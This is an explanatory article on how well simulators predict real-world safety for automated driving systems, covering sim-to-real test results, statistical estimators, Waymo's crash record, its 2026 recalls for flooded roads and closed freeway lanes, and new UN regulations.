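The tests covered two driving systems. In one, a neural network steers directly from camera images. The other detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path around them. On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections. On the hard course, one stood on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with a background that was not in the neural network's training data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

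| Course and system | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, either system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| New room, lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, simulation underestimated the camera system and overestimated the lidar system. The camera system did very badly in simulation and the lidar system did perfectly, but the camera system did better in the real tests, so a developer relying on the simulated results would have chosen the worse system.

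Perception caused most of the disagreement. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The gap between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. Some error came from how the simulated car moved. Given the same commands as the real car, it travelled 30% too far and turned left with a radius 45% too small. These errors seem to have mattered less because the driving software keeps correcting the car's course.

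Mixed reality matched the real results in every row, but it also simulated the least. Its camera images of obstacles scored 0.93 for similarity to real ones, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images. Its score was higher partly because most of each mixed-reality image came from the real camera.

The tests included few runs. If the lidar system were equally likely to fail in simulation and reality, a split at least as uneven as 4 of 8 and 0 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. For the camera system's split of 5 of 5 and 0 of 5, the chance is under 1%. The tests used a slow model car on a track with no moving traffic, and the simulator was not photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, though not necessarily to the same degree.

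### Which gaps researchers have studied

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, reviews 235 studies published since 2018 and shows where research on the gap between simulation and reality has concentrated.

| Part of the gap the study addresses | Studies |
|---|---|
| Perception | 84 |
| Driving scenarios | 51 |
| The whole system | 22 |
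| Actuation (steering, braking and vehicle dynamics) | 21 |
| Behaviour of other road users | 15 |
| Localisation (how the car works out where it is) | 0 |
| Several parts equally | 42 |

These counts overstate how much researchers have measured, because 103 of the studies set out only to reduce the gap. But the figure for road users understates the interest in traffic, since 50 studies include realistic traffic among their targets. Traffic behaviour is hard to test in pairs because researchers can't get drivers on a public road to repeat an encounter, and the other road users on a test track are usually dummies, hired drivers or virtual vehicles. Paired tests therefore provide little information about errors in the simulated drivers.

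Few studies measure safety directly. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 107 studies compared sensor data or perception results, 26 reported a collision rate, 12 reported time to collision or a similar measure, and only 3 reported near misses or safety distances. A more realistic camera image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can determine whether it brakes in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public sets of paired runs with the full table of passes and failures, so that researchers can count false alarms and false confidence separately.

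### Disagreement between simulators

Because real tests are expensive, some researchers compare simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes repeating tests of driver-assistance software in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) reports that in most such comparisons, failures found in one simulator did not recur in another. In one example, a lane-keeping system on a 70-metre road with three bends stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG.

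MultiSim runs every candidate road in two simulators and searches for roads on which the system fails in both. A failure counts as valid if it occurs in all three simulators in the study. Averaged over three lane-keeping systems and several pairs of simulators, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator. A third method, which searches in two simulators separately and then runs the roads found in each one in the other, reached 65%. With BeamNG and Donkey, however, 99% of MultiSim's failures were valid for one system but only 25% for another.

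MultiSim mainly reduces the number of false alarms a developer has to investigate. It doesn't always find more valid failures. For one of the systems, a search in Udacity alone found about as many as the best MultiSim pair. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict how often a system will fail in a more faithful third one, a digital copy of a small car. It multiplies the two simulators' failure probabilities for each type of road. This predicted failures in the third simulator better than either of the first two did alone. The product is a sensible way to rank roads, but it isn't a failure rate. If a system fails half the time and both simulators show this correctly, the product is 25%.

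Both studies used another simulator for the final check. Simulators can share errors, and Udacity and Donkey even use the same game engine. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that the benefits reported so far do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with reality. An ensemble also can't reveal failures that none of its simulators produces, and it may discard a real failure that only one of them reproduces.

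### Control variates across platforms

Real tests can also correct a simulated average. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, the technique that Yang, He and colleagues used to reduce sampling error within one simulator. Let F be a measurement from a real drive, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and let G be the same measurement in simulation. The tester has n scenarios with both measurements and k more with only G. The estimate of the real average μ is

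μ̂ = F̄ + β(Ḡ′ − Ḡ),

where F̄ and Ḡ are the averages over the n paired scenarios, Ḡ′ is the average over the k extra simulations, and β is a weight.

Suppose the real drives average 10 metres, the simulations of those same drives average 12 metres, and the extra simulations average 11.5 metres. The simulator reads 2 metres too high, but this doesn't affect the correction, which uses only the difference between the two simulated averages. The paired scenarios had 0.5 metres more room than the extra ones, so the real average is probably a little high as well. With β at 0.8, the tester lowers the estimate by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 metres, from 10 to 9.6 metres.

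If all the scenarios come from the same distribution, Ḡ and Ḡ′ have the same expected value, however wrong the simulator is. The term in brackets therefore averages zero, and μ̂ averages μ. Its variance is

(1/n)[Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (β²/k) Var(G).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight,

β = [k/(k + n)] · Cov(F, G)/Var(G),

and putting this back into the formula gives

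Var(μ̂) = [Var(F)/n] · [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated measurements. (Estimating β from the same data adds a very small bias.)

Luo and colleagues tested this on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. At intersections, they had 138 paired scenarios and 781 extra simulations. The variance of the estimated average closest distance to another vehicle fell by 82.9%. Matching this precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 samples (138/(1 − 0.829)). The reduction was 69.5% for the same measurement on curvy roads and 81.7% for lane-centre deviation at intersections.

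The formula shows how much a better or worse simulator would have changed the intersection result.

| Correlation with reality | Reduction in variance | Real samples needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.4% | 139 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 175 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 443 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 826 |
| 1 | 85% | 919 |

With a perfect correlation, each extra simulation counts as much as a real drive (138 + 781 = 919). With almost no correlation, the simulations are useless but do no harm. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 for a four-legged robot, and the simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Training a model to predict the real measurement from the simulated one and the robot's commands increased the reduction to 6%.

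With control variates, simulator error makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and the confidence interval reflects the lost precision. A tester can therefore use a faster, less accurate simulator, but still has to drive real miles. Even with unlimited simulations, the variance can't fall below (1 − ρ²)Var(F)/n, and reducing it further requires more real drives or a simulator that matches them more closely.

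The correlations in the driving test were above 0.9, which is unusually high. The simulator reconstructed the scenes that the real car had driven through, and the same driving policy had produced the recordings. If the simulated car followed nearly the same path, it would pass other vehicles at nearly the same distance. The correlation may be lower for new software that drives differently from the recordings. At a correlation of 0.5, roughly that of the pedestrian tests, the method would reduce the variance by only a fifth.

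Control variates correct errors in how the simulator plays out a scenario, but not errors in the base distribution, so the extra simulations also have to represent the same traffic as the real drives. Luo and colleagues used recorded scenes. If a tester instead drew scenes from a fitted traffic model that had too many close cut-ins, Ḡ′ would be wrong and the bias would return.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a closely related method to combine a few real robot trials with many simulations. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) remove the need for paired tests. They train a neural network on data from older tests, other regions or other platforms to predict the measurement from the scenario, then use the network's predictions in place of G. Data from the United States reduced the variance of a driving-accuracy estimate for Germany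 by 15% to 20%. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from using tests of five earlier versions of a driving policy to evaluate the newest one. That experiment used a detailed simulation in place of the real world, so the figure doesn't show how well the method handles differences between simulation and reality.

### Why the method doesn't yet measure crash rates

Every drive gives a value for closest distance and lane-centre deviation, but almost no drive includes a crash. At one crash per million tests, 138 real drives have about a 0.01% chance of including one. If none of the drives includes a crash, F̄ is zero, and so is the estimated covariance between real and simulated crashes. The best weight β and the estimated crash rate are then also zero.

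Fixing β at 1 in advance doesn't help. The 138 paired simulations will almost certainly contain no crashes either, so Ḡ is also zero and the estimate equals Ḡ′, the uncorrected simulated crash rate. The estimator is still unbiased, but in nearly every sample the real drives don't change the simulated crash rate at all.

The formula also gives the number of real tests needed. At one crash per million tests, crude Monte Carlo needs 96 million tests to estimate the crash rate within 20% at 95% confidence. With unlimited simulations, control variates multiply that number by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 leaves 72 million real tests, and even 0.99 leaves 1.9 million. If the simulated and real crash rates are equal, the correlation is roughly the share of simulated crashes that also happen in reality, so a correlation of 0.99 would require about 99% of them to do so. Luo and colleagues limit both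 methods to averages and leave measures of extreme risk to future work.

### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a tester could measure the near-miss rate and extrapolate to the crash rate. In the exponential example, the car crashes when the inverse time to collision exceeds 12, and a near miss can be defined as any value above 6. The near-miss rate is then e⁻⁶, or one in 403 tests, and the crash rate, e⁻¹², is its square. To estimate the crash rate to within 20%, the tester needs the near-miss rate to within about 10%, which takes 155,000 tests, compared with 16 million for counting crashes directly.

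This hundredfold reduction depends on the shape of the tail. If inverse time to collision instead follows a similar-looking generalised Pareto curve with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1, squaring the near-miss rate underestimates the crash rate by a factor of almost six.

A more basic problem is that crashes and near misses can have different causes. A car that brakes late but reliably will have many near misses and few crashes, while one that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian may have few near misses, because it doesn't slow down or swerve when it fails. A software update could make late braking rarer but missed detections more common, so near misses would fall while crashes rose.

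Which run counts as more dangerous also depends on whether danger is measured by distance or by time. In one track run with the hesitating pedestrian, the car came within 2.06 metres, measured between centres, with a minimum time to collision of 2.1 seconds. In another, it stayed 2.79 metres away, but the minimum time to collision was only 1.32 seconds.

Near misses are more useful for checking a simulator, as at the Ann Arbor roundabout, than for replacing crash counts. A tester needs only thousands of real encounters, not millions, to detect that simulated cars have far too few near misses. Even if simulated near misses match real ones well, the tester can't tell from that how often a near miss turns into a crash.

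### Multi-fidelity testing

A tester with several simulators can combine them in a similar way. If G₁ is the result from a detailed simulator and G₂ the result from a cheap one, the real average is

μ = E[F − G₁] + E[G₁ − G₂] + E[G₂].

The tester estimates each term separately. The last term needs many runs, but only of the fast simulator. Each difference needs fewer runs if the two results being compared are similar, because the difference then varies less. Winkelmann and colleagues also combined simulators with different levels of detail, but they used the faster ones only to choose which scenarios to run.

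Luo and colleagues combine two levels of simulation. Other road users follow fixed paths in the first and react in the second, which takes more computing. For one type of scenario, 350 reactive runs and 1,669 fixed-path runs estimated the average error in the car's path as precisely as 715 reactive runs alone. Using a model trained to predict the reactive result from the fixed-path result reduced the number of reactive runs needed from 350 to 303.

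Adding simulators saves computing time, but only the first term, E[F − G₁], involves the real car. For crashes, F − G₁ is zero unless the car crashes only in reality or only in the detailed simulator. If crashes occur once in a million tests and such mismatches are a tenth as common, the tester still needs about 10 million real tests.

To need fewer real tests, the tester would have to make them more dangerous as well. In principle, the tester could draw scenarios from a proposal distribution, run each one both on a track and in the detailed simulator, and multiply the difference in outcome by the scenario's likelihood ratio. Feng, Sun and colleagues already used a real car in importance sampling, in track tests with virtual traffic, but they didn't test its perception. The proposal distribution would still have to cover scenarios in which the real car crashes and the simulated one doesn't,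 and a tester who relies on the simulator to find dangerous scenarios is likely to miss those.

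## Evidence from driverless fleets on public roads

Paired tests contain too few real runs to measure a crash rate. Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven enough miles for their rate of injury crashes to be measured, but not their rate of fatal crashes. A developer could test a simulator's predictions against such a record, but Waymo's published crash data do not include a simulated crash rate for comparison. Crash counts also miss some failures, such as when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 without hitting anything.

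### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) | Reduction |
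|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Waymo takes its data on human crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

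It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the estimated human crash rate by almost half. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, independently reached a similar figure. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found an injury-crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the rate was 1.28 per million miles for driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would report, and they kept only 22% of 736 federal reports on automated vehicles.

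The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, though from a small sample, while Waymo found 84% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right, but a developer checking a simulator should compare it with each city's data separately.

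Automatic emergency braking seems to explain only a small part of the difference in crash rates between Waymo's cars and human-driven cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of such braking, because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. By Waymo's account, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by about an eighth. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo also found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021.

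Waymo's record is also limited because its cities get little snow. Its totals combine every software version since the service began, so they don't show how safe the newest version is.

### Why the fatal crash rate is still uncertain

At the national rate of one fatal crash per 91 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Counting the vehicles involved instead of the crashes would raise this to perhaps four or five. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so three is only a rough estimate for human drivers on Waymo's streets.

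With so few expected crashes, chance has a large effect on the count. The table gives the range of true fatal crash rates compatible with each possible count, using exact 95% Poisson intervals and treating the human figure of three as certain.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Lowest plausible rate, relative to human drivers | Highest plausible rate, relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
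| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Even if the fleet had no fatal crashes, its record would not quite rule out a fatal crash rate as high as the human one. Federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove off. That count covers only one year, so the fleet's total could be higher. If the total is one, the fleet's fatal crash rate could be anywhere from a hundredth of the human rate to nearly twice the human rate.

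If the fleet's true rate is 80% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 570 million miles, twice what it has driven so far, to have a better than 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that its rate is any lower than the human rate.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes and cites simulation results instead. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

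These results are encouraging, but they can't be used to calculate an automated car's fatal crash rate because they include only situations in which human drivers crashed. The car may also crash in situations that people handle easily. Suppose it avoided 90% of human fatal crashes but had a new fault that caused one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Its total would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the same as the human rate.

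### Using the road record to test a simulator

The fleet data now include enough injury crashes to usefully test a simulator's predicted rate. With 183 crashes, the 95% margin of error is about 15%. If a simulator had predicted 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo should have had about 136. The actual count is four standard deviations higher, so the error would be detectable. Serious crashes allow only a weak test, because a count of three is compatible with predictions from one to eight.

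Comparing predicted and actual crashes by type would further check a simulator, since its errors can cancel out in the total. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, but in 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an estimated 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of the human ones. Many front-to-rear crashes depend on how closely people follow an automated car, which crash records from human drivers can't show.

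Waymo's safety page describes the road record as after-the-fact validation of the company's process for approving new software, but doesn't compare the record with any simulated prediction. The low crash rate supports that process as a whole. It doesn't show that the simulator was accurate, because the record would have been the same whether the simulator had predicted a 50% reduction in crashes or a 95% one.

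For a proper comparison, the developer would need to have predicted the crash rate of a particular software version before releasing it, for the same roads and with the same definition of a crash as the road data. Waymo may have made such a prediction internally or published one elsewhere. For other companies, outsiders can't calculate the actual crash rate, because the companies don't have to disclose how many driverless miles they drive.

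### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator in which a neural network generates the camera and lidar data a car would receive, without hand-built roads and vehicles. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data. Because of the video training, the simulator can generate scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. The examples in Waymo (2026) include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

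Engineers can change how the car drives in a recorded scene, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or type a description to change the weather or time of day or to create a new scene. The model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, and a more efficient version handles longer scenes.

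Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes tend to become unrealistic when the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, because the recording doesn't show what the car would have seen. Waymo says its model stays realistic in such cases, but The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluations at launch.

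Realistic-looking video is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a scene can look perfect and be physically impossible, and a model that scores well when it generates video on its own may drift badly once a driving system interacts with it. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) reports tests of two driving world models in which the one with better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions. If the car brakes and the generated scene doesn't slow down correctly, the simulator can't show whether the car would have stopped in time. According to *VehDyn* (2026), researchers have hardly measured whether vehicles in these models obey realistic dynamics. Waymo's model may do better, but outsiders can't tell without published tests.

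### Why prompted scenes don't give a crash rate

A crash rate per mile is the sum, over every kind of situation, of

(encounters per mile) × (chance of a crash per encounter).

An accurate world model could help estimate how likely a car is to crash in a given type of scene, but a typed prompt contains no information about how often such scenes occur on the road. Suppose a car crashes in 20% of generated scenes with a flooded road. The simulated results would be the same whether the car meets a flooded road once per 100,000 miles, which would mean two flood crashes per million miles, or once per 10 million miles, which would mean 0.02.

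Even the 20% depends on which scenes were chosen, as in an adversarial search. "Flooded" could mean a few centimetres of water or a metre, and a prompt doesn't give the probabilities that importance sampling would need to correct for the depths the model generated.

A tester could get the missing frequencies from weather records and the fleet's own logs. If these sources showed how often cars meet water of each depth on each type of road, the tester could generate scenes for every combination and weight each result by how often that combination occurs. This would work only if the model reliably produced the requested depth and realistically simulated what happens when the car drives into the water. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare for rare situations, and using it to find faults doesn't require these frequencies.

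### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, two months after Waymo showed its simulated flood, one of its empty cars came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and slowed down, but then drove into it, according to the recall notice Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

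Waymo had no software fix ready. The same day, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars from driving where and when faster roads had a high risk of flooding. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall notice, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

The April failure occurred after the car had detected the water, so it was at least partly a failure of planning. A simpler simulator, without photorealistic video, could have exposed the same decision by feeding the planning software a detection of deep water ahead on a 40 mph road. The flood in Waymo's demonstration was different, with still water in a residential cul-de-sac, so even a good result there would be little evidence of how the car would behave on faster roads.

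### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began driverless passenger rides on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later statements from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) record what happened in construction zones in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six separate events, Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix |
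| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway service with updated software |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
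| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

According to the recall notice, the cars may have entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them or because they gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

The DMV said the November incidents happened despite these corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present in the construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets.

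On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no finished remedy yet. The other concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which something briefly blocked the car's view of an officer whose directions it was following.

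### What the failures show about testing

None of the construction-zone entries affects the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and the company reported no collisions or injuries from the November closures. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate on city streets and still have a serious problem on freeways. A simulator that counted only collisions would also miss this problem, because it would record a drive through an empty closed lane as safe. To find it, the tester has to count entering the closed lane as a failure.

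The sixteen entries in the table were also clustered on four dates, with twelve of them on two of those dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, so every car that reaches a confusing closure can fail in the same way. The Poisson intervals for crash rates assume that crashes are independent, so they would be too narrow if crashes clustered like this.

Waymo's tests before release clearly did not prevent these failures, but there are several possible reasons:

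- The tests didn't include this kind of flood or closure.
- They included it, but the simulated car behaved better than the real one.
- The simulated car failed, but Waymo judged the situation too rare to delay the release.

The first would be a gap in the scenarios, the second a modelling error, and the third an error in the assumed frequency or a decision to accept the risk. The recall notices don't show which of these occurred. To find out, an investigator would need the scenarios Waymo ran before each release, the frequencies it assigned to them and the results for that software version. The notices also don't give a failure rate, because they omit how many freeway miles the cars drove and how many closures they handled correctly.

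Failures that recur after a fix are more informative. Waymo presumably tested the June update before returning to freeways, yet its cars entered another closed zone in November. Similarly, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. Testing a fix on the situations that prompted it can easily miss variants.

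Combinations of hazards make such gaps hard to close. A list of 100 kinds of freeway hazard gives 4,950 possible pairs, before counting variations in speed, weather or cone position. A car that handles construction zones and other hazards separately may still fail when it has to choose between them.

### What regulators require of a simulator

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, and monitor its performance after release.

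The rules require a safety case rather than a single credibility score. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to a UN meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan's representative said the rules rely more on this argument and on monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises draft guidance from May 2026, which covers how to establish a simulator's credibility but adds no new obligations.

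This flexibility is sensible because a simulator for testing brakes needs different evidence from one for estimating crash rates. It also leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement. A manufacturer could show that its simulated brakes and cameras closely match real ones and still have no good evidence of how often its cars will meet a confusing lane closure. If manufacturers had to record a predicted crash rate before release, the required monitoring could test that prediction.

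The UN working party's secretary expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States voted for them under a 1998 agreement that doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals, and the vote alone doesn't change US law.

In Waymo's case, US regulators have acted mainly after failures on the road. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and oversees recalls, but the two 2026 recall notices contain no simulation results or evidence that a simulator is credible. California's DMV will keep its freeway ban until Waymo shows that its fixes work. In its public statement, the DMV asks for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but does not specify what part simulation may play. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a specialist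 behind the wheel.
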